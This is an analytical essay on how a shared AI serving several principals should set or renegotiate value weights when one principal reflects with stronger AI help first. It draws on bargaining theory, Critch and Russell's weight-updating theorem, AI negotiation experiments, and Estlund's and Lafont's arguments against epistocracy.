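# Unequal access to AI-assisted reflection and the renegotiation of value weights in a shared AI

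## What happens when some principals reflect first

A shared AI acts on behalf of several principals at once, which may be people, groups or states. Principals often want different things, so the system needs a rule for how much each one's values count when it chooses between options. The number this rule assigns to each principal is that principal's value weight. Most such rules treat the values themselves as given. But people change their minds, and AI systems can now help them examine, test and revise what they value. Access to that help is uneven, so some principals will go through AI-assisted reflection sooner or more thoroughly than others, come out with new positions and want to renegotiate the weights.

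Ada and Ben are two hypothetical principals, each standing for a group. One AI serves both and divides 100 units of resources a year between their projects, parks for Ada and clinics for Ben. They have equal standing, and their fallback if they reach no agreement is that each gets nothing. Ada's own AI system is stronger than Ben's, and she spends a month going over her values with it. She used to want parks for the people who walk in them, and now thinks that the wild animals living there count as well. Ben has not begun to reflect, so Ada is the earlier reflector and Ben the later reflector. Ada now wants to renegotiate the agreement that sets the shared AI's goals. No experiment has yet followed two principals through this whole sequence, so the evidence comes from similar cases and applies only in part.

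The separate parts of this story are familiar. In the discussions that *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) analyses, people describe using chatbots to think through ethical dilemmas and the purpose of their lives. Some also doubt that an AI system should have any part in shaping moral or religious belief. This doubt is fair, because a person can come away from a chatbot with values that are not really her own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models can disempower their users, counts a changed position as genuine moral learning if the user has thought over the AI's perspective and feels that the new view authentically represents her. It also accepts cases where the AI helps someone put into words values she already held. Ada's month of reflection meets this standard by stipulation, but real reflection may not.

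Her advantage over Ben is realistic too. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes differences in the availability, quality and quantity of the AI agents people can use, and *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when agents negotiate, the side with the weaker agent predictably loses. A better system could therefore help Ada both when she reflects and when she bargains over the result.

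Ada is working towards what moral philosophers call reflective equilibrium. A person reaches it when her general principles and moral judgments agree, after she has adjusted each to the other in light of the relevant arguments and theories. The full ideal would require considering every plausible principle and every argument for it, which nobody manages, so people only approach the ideal.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry, following the philosopher John Rawls, lists three conditions for the judgments that go into the process: ability (being reasonably well informed, for instance), opportunity (not being frightened or upset) and the desire to decide rightly. Ben may fall short on the first two through no fault of his own, because he lacks reflective resources (a capable AI system, time, information, skill and freedom from pressure). Ada has difficulty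 with the third. Rawls's test for it is that the person should not stand to gain or lose from the outcome of her deliberation, and Ada stands to gain if revised values earn a larger say.

### Rules for weighing the principals

Developers rarely choose value weights openly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard training method, they fit a model to many people's ratings of an AI's answers and then train the AI to score well on that model. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026) observes that this method reconciles competing preferences once, before the AI learns from the result, using a rule that nobody writes down. Other researchers have proposed ways to represent more people's values, but *Constructive Alignment* (2026) finds that this work does not explicitly address how those values change. Ada and Ben need an explicit rule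 because they cannot argue about weights that nobody can see. Theorists offer three main candidates for this rule.

The simplest way for the AI to combine its principals' values is a weighted sum. If Ada's and Ben's utilities, U₁ and U₂, measure how much each values an outcome, and w₁ and w₂ are their value weights, the AI picks the option with the highest w₁U₁ + w₂U₂. The economist John Harsanyi's 1955 paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* gave this rule its classic defence. It proved that if the individuals and the group all rank risky prospects by expected utility, and the group's ranking respects the individuals' rankings wherever they are unanimous, then the group must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities.

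The theorem shows that the rule must be a weighted sum but doesn't determine the weights. It also applies to only one fixed set of preferences at a time. Once Ada's preferences change, the theorem guarantees that some weights will fit the new preferences, but the proof doesn't relate them to the old weights. The result can also be sensitive to small changes in the weights. If every unit is worth the same to its owner as the one before, equal weights give every division of the 100 units the same score, and slightly unequal weights give all 100 to one side. A division in between scores highest only when each further unit is worth less to whoever gets it.

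A different approach starts from the fallback, which is what each party would get without cooperation. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) showed that, under a few conditions for a fair bargain, two parties should choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback. This agreement is called the Nash bargaining solution. If Ada and Ben each value their own units one for one, an even split gives a product of 50 × 50 = 2,500 and a 60–40 split gives only 2,400, so the solution is an even split.

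Nash's example is a barter between Bill and Jack, who each own a few objects and value them differently. In the solution, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. Had Bill kept it, the gains would have been 14 and 4, so the sum would have risen from 17 to 18 but the product would have fallen to 56. Maximising an equally weighted sum would therefore leave the ball with Bill, while maximising the product gives it to Jack, who gains less from the trade. Nash's solution also stays the same if all of one party's utilities are multiplied by ten, whereas the result of a sum can change. This difference matters for people whose values are changing.

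Value weights enter Nash's formula as exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use the version that maximises (U₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (U₂ − d₂)^p₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the utilities of the fallback and p₁ and p₂ are the weights. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 would change the even split between Ada and Ben to 60 and 40. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also stress that the outcome depends heavily on the fallback, because a party that stands to gain little from agreeing is in the stronger position.

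Nash acknowledged that he was idealising the two bargainers. He assumed that they are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, that each can accurately compare his own desires, and that each fully knows the other's tastes. Ada and Ben met these assumptions at best roughly when they first agreed, and they meet them less well a month later. Ben does not know what Ada now wants until she tells him, and then he has only her word for it. He may also suspect that she has compared her desires more carefully than he has compared his. If she uses her AI system to help her negotiate, they will no longer be equally skilled either.

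The third candidate is the moral parliament, in which delegates for different moral views hold seats in proportion to each view's weight, bargain with one another and then vote. Bostrom sketched the model in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) as a guide for a person who does not know which moral theory is correct, and Newberry and Ord worked it out at length in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In their example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence (degree of belief) in a view on which only human welfare counts, 30% in one that adds the welfare of vertebrates, 10% in one that adds all animals, and 20% in a flat prohibition on pork. Each percentage point gives a view one delegate in a parliament of 100. The largest bloc wants pork pie, which every other bloc opposes. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on lentil curry, which is few delegates' first choice,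 because none of them strongly objects to it.

They do this with a device that Bostrom had already suggested. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small bloc is worth bargaining with. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. This approach is closely linked to Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the bargainers' gains. A participant in the forum thread *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* worked out that maximising this product over all the delegates amounts to giving each theory's gain an exponent proportional to its number of seats.

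Kira holds all the seats in her parliament, so if she grows more confident that animals matter, seats move from one theory to another and nobody else loses anything. If Ada and Ben share a parliament with 50 delegates each, Ada's change of view alters the instructions she gives her own 50. Raising her share to 60 would mean taking ten seats from Ben, who has not changed his mind. It is an open question whether a model built for one person's doubts can justify that.

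### What "updating" can mean

After Ada's month somebody will propose to update the shared AI, and the word covers several things that Ben should not treat alike.

Ada may only be asking the AI to serve her revised utility function in place of the old one, with her weight still at one half. If she now wants her units spent on hedgerows instead of lawns, Ben has little reason to object. He has more reason if her new values concern his clinics or change how much she gains from a deal, because the division of the 100 units can then change even if the weights don't.

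Reweighting is a deliberate change in the value weights, such as raising Ada's from 0.5 to 0.6 and lowering Ben's to 0.4. Ada could ask for this without changing what she wants the AI to do, or vice versa.

A renegotiation reopens the whole agreement, including the rule for combining values and perhaps the fallback. Ben might end up better or worse off. The theory of moral parliaments offers little help here, because Newberry and Ord leave for later work the question of when a parliament may overturn its decisions or repeal its policies. One contributor to the forum thread raised the idea that delegates might insure one another against losing influence when credences shift, but set it aside because it would complicate the mathematics.

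Designs for AI systems that keep up with changing values tend to treat these cases alike. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) proposes that a jury of small models, each fitted to one person's preferences, vote on an AI's candidate answers. The operators regularly recruit new people, fit models to them and drop the longest-serving jurors. Freedman says the mathematical model does not distinguish between individuals changing their minds and different individuals taking their place. That is reasonable if the aim is to follow a society's average. But Ben is a party to an agreement, so it matters to him whether Ada's side has changed its opinions or added jurors.

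Freedman's trial of the design also suggests why a rule that both sides accepted without much thought can become contested when one side's views change. Freedman simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries and had them vote on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. Juries from a single century elected the same answer under all four rules in seven of nine cases. Juries that mixed the centuries did so in one case of three. On gender equality, the mixed jury most often elected the sixteenth-century favourite under two of the rules and the twentieth-century favourite under the other two. Freedman set the jurors' values by hand and used only three questions, so the figures are only an illustration. Still, it is plausible that the choice of rule will matter more for Ada and Ben as reflection moves their views further apart,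 and they chose their rule when their views were closer.

### Changed beliefs and changed values

Part of Ada's new position may come from new facts rather than new values. If she learns during her month that shade trees prevent deaths in heatwaves, she will ask for more trees even though her values have not changed, and Ben may well agree once he sees the evidence. Her new concern for wild animals is a change in values, because Ben could accept every fact she presents and still think that clinics come first.

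*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives a precise argument for letting influence follow accurate beliefs. In its example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. Before they see it, both would rather give it all to Alice if it is red and all to Bob if it is green than split it evenly. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from that policy, compared with a certain 20 from an even split. Maximising a weighted sum of their utilities with constant weights cannot produce that policy.

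Critch and Russell prove in general that the AI must in effect multiply each principal's weight by the probability that this principal's beliefs gave to what the AI has since observed. This holds if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, as each principal judges it. If the weights start equal, observing a red cake shifts them to nine to one in Alice's favour. When the principals share the same beliefs, the factor is the same for both, so their relative weights do not change and the result reduces to Harsanyi's rule.

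This change in weights needs no renegotiation, because both principals accepted it before the evidence came in. A principal gains weight by predicting well. The theorem holds the principals' utility functions fixed, and Ada's concern for animals includes no forecast that the AI could score, so she cannot appeal to the result to claim more weight for her revised values. She might appeal to it for the shade trees, if the original agreement allowed such shifts. Critch and Russell suggest that future agreements might let principals trade information for adjustments to the weights, which would give Ada something to offer Ben. They leave to later work the case of principals who, like Ada and Ben, stay active after the system starts running.

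### Two questions and five answers

Separating beliefs from values leaves two questions. Should views that one principal has revised through reflection gain weight over views that another has not yet examined? Must the principals have equal resources for reflection before anyone may reopen the agreement? There are five main answers.

- Weight belongs to people, so Ada and Ben keep equal weights however much either has reflected.
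- Reflected values should count for more, so Ada has a claim to extra weight until Ben catches up.
- Reflective resources must be equal first, so any renegotiation waits until Ben has had a comparable chance to reflect.
- The AI should estimate what both would think after reflection, and act on the estimates.
- Weights should move only on terms that Ada and Ben agreed in advance, before either knew who would reflect first.

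## How one side's reflection shifts the bargain without a vote on weights

All five answers concern what Ada's and Ben's weights ought to be. But Ada's share of the 100 units can grow even if the weights don't change. Her new values may change how much she values each additional unit, her new beliefs may help her win bets in the agreement, or her AI system may negotiate better than Ben's.

### What a further unit is worth

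So far Ada and Ben have valued each unit as much as the one before. In real projects, each added unit usually brings less benefit. For example, a town's first clinic treats more people than its tenth. Suppose Ada and Ben each value a share x of the budget as √x, where x runs from 0 to 1. The whole budget is then worth 1 to its owner and half of it is worth about 0.71, so the first half adds more than twice as much value as the second. Since Ada and Ben are in the same position, any rule that treats them alike splits the budget evenly.

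When Ada wanted parks for walkers, the tenth park added little because the first nine had room for nearly everyone. On reflection, she wants them for wild animals, which will fill the tenth park as readily as the first. She concludes that every further unit matters as much as the first, so her utility becomes x. Ben's utility from the rest of the budget is still √(1 − x). Ada's new share depends on the rule that the shared AI follows.

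Under a fixed division she keeps 50%, because utilities play no part in it.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of Nash's conditions and derived a different solution, which gives both parties the same fraction of the most each could get from any agreement. For Ada and Ben, that maximum is the whole budget, worth 1 to each, so the rule requires x = √(1 − x). Squaring both sides gives x² = 1 − x, so x ≈ 0.618. Ada gets 61.8% of the budget, and each of them gets 61.8% of the utility they would get from all of it.

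Nash's rule maximises the product x√(1 − x). At the even split, moving one unit from Ben to Ada would raise her utility by 2%, since she has 50 units and values them all equally, but lower his by only about 1%. The product therefore rises as units move to Ada, until she has 66.7 and Ben has 33.3. At that point, moving another unit would change both utilities by the same percentage, about 1.5%.

The last rule puts each utility on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole budget, then adds the two with equal weights. If x is Ada's share, the rule maximises x + √(1 − x). Moving a small amount of budget from Ben to Ada raises her utility by that amount and lowers his by 1/(2√(1 − x)) times that amount. The gain and loss are equal when √(1 − x) is one half, which gives Ben 25% of the budget and Ada 75%.

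Reflection can also move Ada the other way. She might come to care mostly about a refuge for a few rare species, and a small budget would nearly secure it. If her utility becomes the fourth root of x, her share shrinks under every rule except the fixed division.

| Rule | Ada's share at first | Her utility becomes x | Her utility becomes the fourth root of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed division | 50% | 50% | 50% |
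| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 50% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Nash | 50% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Equal weights on utilities scaled from 0 to 1 | 50% | 75% | 31.0% |

The order of the last three rows follows from a general result. According to Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining solution*, Cao showed in 1982 that with two parties Nash's solution always lies between the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the sum of scaled utilities. For utilities of the kind in the table, Ada's share under Nash's rule is a/(a + b), where a is her exponent and b is Ben's. If Ben later came to see his clinics as she sees her parks, the split would be equal again.

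Keeping the weights fixed is therefore not neutral under these rules, because Ada's reflection still shifts the budget toward her. Ben loses a third of his budget under Nash's rule and half under the scaled sum, though he hasn't changed his mind about anything. If neither of them had reflected, raising Ada's weight from one half to two thirds would have moved Nash's solution by the same amount. Keeping an equal split after her reflection would require cutting her weight to one third.

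The choice of scale also affects the split. If the AI counted Ada's utility as the number of units she gets, and Ben's as the square root of his number, equal weights would give her 99.75 of the 100 units. Scaling each person's utility from 0 to 1 prevents this, but it is also a decision about how much each principal counts.

Economists know this effect as a result about risk. In Nash's theory, a utility function describes how someone chooses between gambles. With her old utility, Ada would have accepted a certain 25 units in place of an even chance of getting all 100 or nothing. Now she would insist on 50. In *Risk Aversion and Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1981), Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that any given opponent does worse against the less risk-averse of two bargainers, under both Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. A more cautious party settles for less because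 it has more to fear from a breakdown.

So Ada gains because her new values make her more willing to gamble, which is hard to defend as a reward for reflection. The formula would give her the same 66.7% if a flattering chatbot had talked her into the new view, and it would penalise her for a wiser view that left her content with less.

*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that the result also depends on how the parties feel about breakdown and other very bad outcomes. A bargainer can be more averse than a rival to every other risk and still be tougher against all opponents. So under Nash's rule, we can't tell who is tougher just from the parties' attitudes to risks that involve only good outcomes.

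Suppose both principals start again with square roots, and Ada discovers only that she has no use for more than 80 units. Nash's rule still gives her 50. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives her 44.4, because the most she could gain has shrunk and the same fraction of it takes fewer units. The scaled sum gives her 55.6, because she now reaches the top of her scale at 80 units, so each unit counts for more. Ada and Ben could therefore agree about what she has learned but disagree about whether her share should rise, fall or stay the same.

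Caution can even help a bargainer when agreements are themselves gambles. Roth and Rothblum (1982) explain in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* that if a deal might leave someone worse off than no deal at all, a more risk-averse party needs better terms before agreeing to it. A shared AI may well take on projects that can fail this badly. Ada could then lose units by becoming bolder, since she would need less compensation for the risk than Ben would.

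Ben can't check what Ada now values, so she can also gain by misreporting it. Under Nash's rule she gets 16.7 more units by saying that every unit matters equally, whether or not she believes it. If reflection leads her to favour a modest refuge, she has a reason to hide that. A fixed division removes both incentives, but it also ignores real differences in what the budget can do for each side. Where there are several kinds of resource, it rules out trades that would help both sides.

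### Bets on the facts

Ada's month of reflection may leave her with better forecasts as well as new values, and an agreement can give more influence to whoever forecasts better, as it did for Alice and Bob with their cake.

As a formula, Critch and Russell's rule for such agreements is:

new ratio of weights = (w₁ × P₁) : (w₂ × P₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities, under each principal's original beliefs, of what the AI has since observed. If the cake is red, Alice's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The robot would share the cake if her weight were between one third and two thirds, but at 0.9 it gives her all of it. Critch and Russell compare the process to settling a bet. If two people disagree about a celebrity's birth year and bet on it, the answer matters to both, even though neither had any other use for it.

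Small advantages grow quickly because the AI multiplies them together. Suppose the shared AI checks one forecast a month, and each time Ada gave the actual outcome a probability of 60% while Ben gave it 50%. After a year the ratio is 1.2 to the twelfth power, or about 8.9 to 1, which is almost the same effect as the cake had.

Ada's new values don't raise her weight in this way, but any weight she earns with forecasts applies to everything she wants. If she is right about shade trees and heatwaves, her weight rises, and the AI also applies the higher weight to her concern for wild animals, which no observation has tested. Ben could ask for a separate weight for each subject, but by the theorem, they would then generally give up some of the gains they both expect from betting.

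Under the theorem, the principals are scored on the beliefs they held when they created the AI, so any improvement in Ada's forecasts during her month doesn't help her under the existing agreement. It can help her when the two renegotiate, because a new agreement would start from her new beliefs and Ben's old ones.

Ben should hesitate before he signs an agreement that contains such bets. The 27 that Bob expects from betting on the cake is only his own estimate. If Alice's probabilities are accurate, Bob has a one in ten chance of getting the cake and can expect 3, far less than the 20 he would get from sharing. The bet also lowers their combined total from 40 to 30, whatever the colour, and it appeals to both of them only because they disagree about the probabilities.

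Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already taken the disagreement into account, so neither wants to revise their own beliefs further. They call this assumption critical, and Ben is unlikely to meet it. If he knows that Ada's system forecasts better than his, its disagreement with him is evidence that he is wrong, and so is her eagerness to bet. He would do better to ask for her forecasts and the reasons behind them before betting. If they persuade him, he and Ada will have no disagreement left to bet on. If he can't check them, he can still propose terms that don't depend on the disputed facts.

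The stakes could be much larger than a cake. In an earlier version of the argument, *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) considers two nations that must choose between sharing one very powerful AI and racing to build separate ones. Allowing bets makes sharing more attractive to both at the outset. But as Critch and Russell point out, this helps only if the principals still uphold the contract once the bets are settled. A nation whose weight had fallen from one half to one tenth would have strong reason to want to reopen the agreement.

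### Skill at the table

Ada might also gain without any change in what she wants or believes, if her AI system bargains better than Ben's. Some of the best evidence on this comes from *Project Deal* (2026), an office flea market for which the AI company Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. AI agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

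The company ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants actually exchanged goods based on only one of the all-Opus markets, and they didn't learn which market it was until they had answered a survey about all four.

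Participants did better with Opus than with Haiku, completing 2.07 more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

People hardly noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a gap that chance could easily produce. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or sales, so people could not make up for a weaker agent that way.

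Random assignment makes it likely that the model caused the difference in completed deals. The price figures are less reliable because they cover only the items that sold, and Anthropic notes that Opus may also have been better at finding good opportunities. The participants were volunteers trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they may have judged fairness generously. Still, each of them saw the results of all four markets side by side, whereas Ben would see only one agreement.

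In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Zhu, Sun and colleagues found gaps in the same direction when AI agents haggled over electronics, vehicles and property. They compared three weaker models with DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time. Buyers with a weaker agent paid 1 to 2% more than buyers with the strong one, while sellers with a weaker agent took in 7 to 14% less, so having a weaker agent hurt sellers much more than buyers.

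A larger experiment shows that the stronger model does not always win. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than the company's weaker GPT-5-mini in both roles, taking 65% of the gains as the seller and 52% as the buyer. But this pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's most capable model, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27% of the gains when selling to the other two companies' top models, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48%.

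Instructions about patience made an even larger difference. Liang and Xu told each agent how much its side lost with every round of delay. In the contests between the two OpenAI models, buyers got about 67% of the gains when they were more patient and about 26% when the seller was. Ben might therefore do more for himself by telling his agent that he can wait than by paying for a better model. This differs from telling an agent to be tough, which achieved little in Project Deal. However, both agents in the experiment knew how patient the other was, and Ada might not believe that Ben can wait.

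Weak models did the most harm by accepting deals they should have refused. When each model negotiated with a copy of itself, the weakest group agreed to contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations. The middle group did so in 0.6%, and the strongest never did. All the models had instructions to reject such contracts. A negotiator this weak could leave Ben worse off than his fallback, which neither Nash's rule nor Kalai and Smorodinsky's would do.

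All these experiments involve prices or contract terms with a known value in money, and the experimenters set what each side wanted before the talks began. Ada and Ben are bargaining over what an AI should aim at, and their wishes may change as they talk. A stronger system could then help Ada in a way it couldn't help someone selling a bicycle, by persuading Ben to care less about clinics. Ben might also find it harder to tell that he had done badly, because there is no standard rate for trading clinics against wildlife habitat, as there is a market price for a used bicycle.

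Other differences favour Ben. He can take advice, sleep on an offer and refuse it, whereas the people in Project Deal had handed over the whole decision. The experiments make it plausible that a better system would get Ada better terms without Ben noticing, but they don't show how much better.

### Thinking as a bargaining move

If reflection gives Ada an advantage in bargaining, she has a reason to buy more of it than she and Ben would choose together. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2009) models this with a buyer and a seller who can either sign a standard contract or first spend resources looking for possible flaws in it.

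Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the wording of a standard agreement contains a fault that would later leave Ada 30 units worse off. Repairing it at that stage would use up 5 units and require Ben's cooperation. The repair would then be worth 25 units to her, and if the two are equally strong bargainers, Ben can demand half of that, 12.5, in return for cooperating. A fault would therefore leave her 17.5 units worse off in total. Both know this might happen, so the original terms already include a discount of 3 for her, half of the expected loss of 6.

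If Ada finds the fault before signing, they can correct it at no cost. She saves 17.5 and gives up the discount of 3, so she is 14.5 better off. Ben loses the 12.5 he could have charged but no longer has to give the discount, so he is 9.5 worse off. Together they gain only the 5 units that the repair would have used up.

Since the fault exists in only one case out of five, a search that is certain to find it is worth 2.9 to Ada and 1 to the pair. If the search costs 2, she will pay for it and the pair will be worse off overall. The extra thinking mostly moves value from Ben to her. Tirole calls such effort rent-seeking, meaning effort spent on getting a larger share of what already exists. If the repair cost nothing, the whole search would be rent-seeking.

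Ada can also think too little. This happens when later repairs take a lot of effort compared with what they achieve, because she bears the whole burden of thinking while Ben shares in the savings. Whether she thinks too much or too little depends on the details of the agreement. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2009), in *Satisficing Contracts*, use a different model and also conclude that conflict between the parties tends to produce more deliberation before signing than would be best for them jointly.

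Ada's month of thinking may still have been worthwhile. In these models, thinking is useful only for its effect on the contract, but she may have good reasons of her own for wanting to know whether animals matter. The worry about thinking too much applies only to the thinking she does with the negotiation in mind. Tirole also finds that parties tend to look for problems that would hurt themselves and neglect those that would hurt the other side. If Ada asks her AI system to examine the agreement, she will probably ask it to look for problems that would hurt her.

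What a party thinks about can matter as much as how much it thinks. In *Deliberation in Equilibrium* (2000) and *Bargaining with limited computation* (2001), Larson and Sandholm study two parties whose computing time is free but limited. Their example is a pair of delivery companies that might pool their vans. Each can spend its computing time planning its own routes, the other's routes or the joint ones. At a deadline, one company makes a single offer, which the other accepts or refuses.

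A company that knows it will receive the offer rather than make it does best to work only on its own routes. Better routes improve its fallback, so the other company must offer more. If they reach a deal, nobody drives those routes, and the planning has only raised the offer.

Ada could use her stronger system in the same way. Until now, both principals would have got nothing without a deal. Suppose instead that Ada's system works out how she could get the equivalent of 20 units without Ben. If both of them value units one for one, as they did at the outset, Nash's rule raises her share from 50 to 60, even if she never carries out the plan and hasn't revised any of her values.

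Tirole's model also implies that Ada has a reason to play down how much help she has had while she negotiates. She got her discount of 3 because Ben thought she had not looked for the fault. If he had believed that she had searched thoroughly and found nothing, he would have offered a smaller discount or none. Tirole concludes that the best position for a buyer is to be bright without seeming so. But Ben can't judge whether to bet against Ada's forecasts without knowing how much help she has had.

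## The view that weight belongs to people, however much they have reflected

On the view that weight belongs to people, Ada's month of reflection gave her something new to ask for but no stronger claim to get it. She and Ben each had half the weight before either had reflected, because each represents people who must live with what the shared AI does, and her month didn't change how many people either of them represents. With the half she already has, she can tell the AI to serve wild animals instead of walkers, offer Ben trades and try to persuade him.

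Ada will reply that her values are now better, and that an AI should give more weight to better values. Defenders of equal weights can accept that her values have improved, but they deny that this entitles her to more weight.

### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has authority because they know better: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to the government that rules them, so its authority needs some other basis.

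Estlund answers that a justification for authority must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. If someone objects to a law because he thinks his race should rule the others, his view is unqualified and he has no veto. But a qualified view can still be mistaken. Even if the pope knows God's will, an atheist can reasonably doubt it, so the state may not coerce atheists on Catholic grounds.

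Even if animals matter as much as Ada now believes, she can't justify taking weight from Ben by saying that she is right, because his doubts are neither crazy nor vicious. He could even agree that reflection usually improves people's judgment and still doubt that it improved hers.

One could object that equal weights need the same universal approval, because Ada also doubts Ben's judgment and every unit he spends on clinics is one that she can't spend on wetlands. Estlund replies that only the inequality needs this kind of justification, because unequal votes put some people under the rule of others in a way that equal votes don't. *Estlund on Epistocracy* disputes his conclusion, arguing that the acceptability requirement doesn't rule out unequal votes. Ben's best response is that his half never depended on a claim to be wise, so Ada's doubts about his wisdom don't undermine it.

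Estlund rules out extra weight for superior wisdom, but not for other reasons, such as representing more people. He says he does not aim to defend equal voting, and he notes that a voter in Rhode Island has more power over the choice of president than one in New York. Since Ada and Ben are parties to an agreement, Ben can also consent, as the patient does. He might accept a 60–40 split in return for something he wants, but Ada and the AI's developer may not impose it on him.

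### Hidden biases among the well advised

Estlund first published his second objection, the demographic objection, in a 2003 essay, *Why Not Epistocracy?* (epistocracy means rule by those who know best). According to Landa and Pevnick (2019), most democratic theorists think that this objection, together with reasonable disagreement about who is wiser, makes epistocracy unjustifiable.

The demographic objection is that people who qualify as wiser may share biases that do more harm than their extra knowledge does good. Estlund accepts that a well-educated population would rule more wisely than a poorly educated one, but it doesn't follow that a country should give its educated citizens more votes. Graduates come disproportionately from certain races and classes, and extra votes would magnify the effect of whatever those groups fail to notice. Literacy tests in the American South kept many poor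 black citizens from voting, and so excluded people who had experienced a major form of injustice firsthand.

One possible fix is to give the extra votes only to a group of graduates who match the population by race, class and gender. Estlund replies that this group might still include an unusually high number of racists, which no survey could reliably detect, or have some other bias that nobody has thought of. Given how often privileged groups have ruled badly, he thinks this suspicion is reasonable enough to rule out the extra votes.

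Suppose a developer offers extra weight to principals who do well on a test of reflection, which measures how consistent their values are and how many objections they have considered. Those who pass will tend to be rich, because they can pay for better AI. Even if the developer corrects for wealth, those who pass may have picked up the leanings of the system that advised them. If a popular model rates arguments about animals as unusually persuasive, its users will drift the same way and may take their agreement as a sign that they are right. The test would then favour the people whom the model had influenced most. Ingham and Wiens argue more generally in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy* that selecting voters for their observed competence will often produce a biased group.

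If a bare suspicion of some unknown bias were enough, the objection would defeat every claim to better judgment, however good the evidence, because nobody can rule out a bias that nobody has thought of. Estlund himself says he would want to hear more from someone who objected on that ground alone. *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* argues that some forms of epistocracy escape the problem altogether. With AI, people could investigate some of the suspected biases. If a lottery decided who got the better system, wealth would no longer explain who passed the test. Comparing users of different models after they had reflected would show how much each model influences its users' values. Without checks like these, Ben has good reason to doubt that a high score shows better values.

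By the same reasoning, Ben can't claim extra weight on the grounds that people who depend on clinics understand illness better than Ada does. Estlund considers the idea that rural voters, or victims of injustice, see things that others miss, and replies that their experience may limit them in other ways.

Lafont (2020), in *Democracy without Shortcuts*, gives another reason not to penalise Ben. Opponents of women's rights long cited women's ignorance of politics as a reason to deny them the vote. Where women were ignorant, it was largely because they had little access to education and public life, so their exclusion was used to justify excluding them further. If Ben hasn't reflected because he couldn't afford a good AI system, cutting his weight would similarly penalise him for his lack of access. It would also leave him with less money to catch up.

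### Deferring to other people's better selves

Lafont argues mainly against the proposal to let citizens' assemblies make binding decisions. In these assemblies, a small group of ordinary people chosen by lottery study balanced briefings and discuss an issue with the help of trained moderators. Supporters say that an assembly resembles the public because its members are a random sample, and that it turns their first impressions into considered opinions.

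Lafont replies that deliberation makes the members of a citizens' jury less representative of the public, because they often change their minds, sometimes dramatically. In Leicester, England, a citizens' jury on hospital restructuring recommended one plan while 150,000 people signed a petition for another. The public had not elected the jurors and could not hold them to account, so Lafont sees no basis for ranking their judgment above the public's.

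Accepting such a body's decisions would require what Lafont calls blind deference. People defer blindly when they have no reason to expect that someone else's decision will match the one they would reach after careful thought. Lafont gives the example of a voter who chooses a candidate by tossing a coin in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to her critics. A voter who follows a charity because she shares its aims isn't deferring blindly, even if she knows none of the policy's details.

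Lafont's objection would remain even if assemblies could perfectly predict what most people would think after deliberating, because any particular person might have ended up in the minority. She describes citizens under such a system as "dominated by their better selves but dominated nonetheless", and some of them would have to follow the majority's views even though they would still disagree after deliberating.

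In one way, her argument is even stronger against Ada than against an assembly. The assembly at least starts as a random sample, and its members hear from people unlike themselves. Ada represents only her own side, and she reached her new view by talking to an AI system. Ben has no particular reason to think a month of reflection would lead him to the same view.

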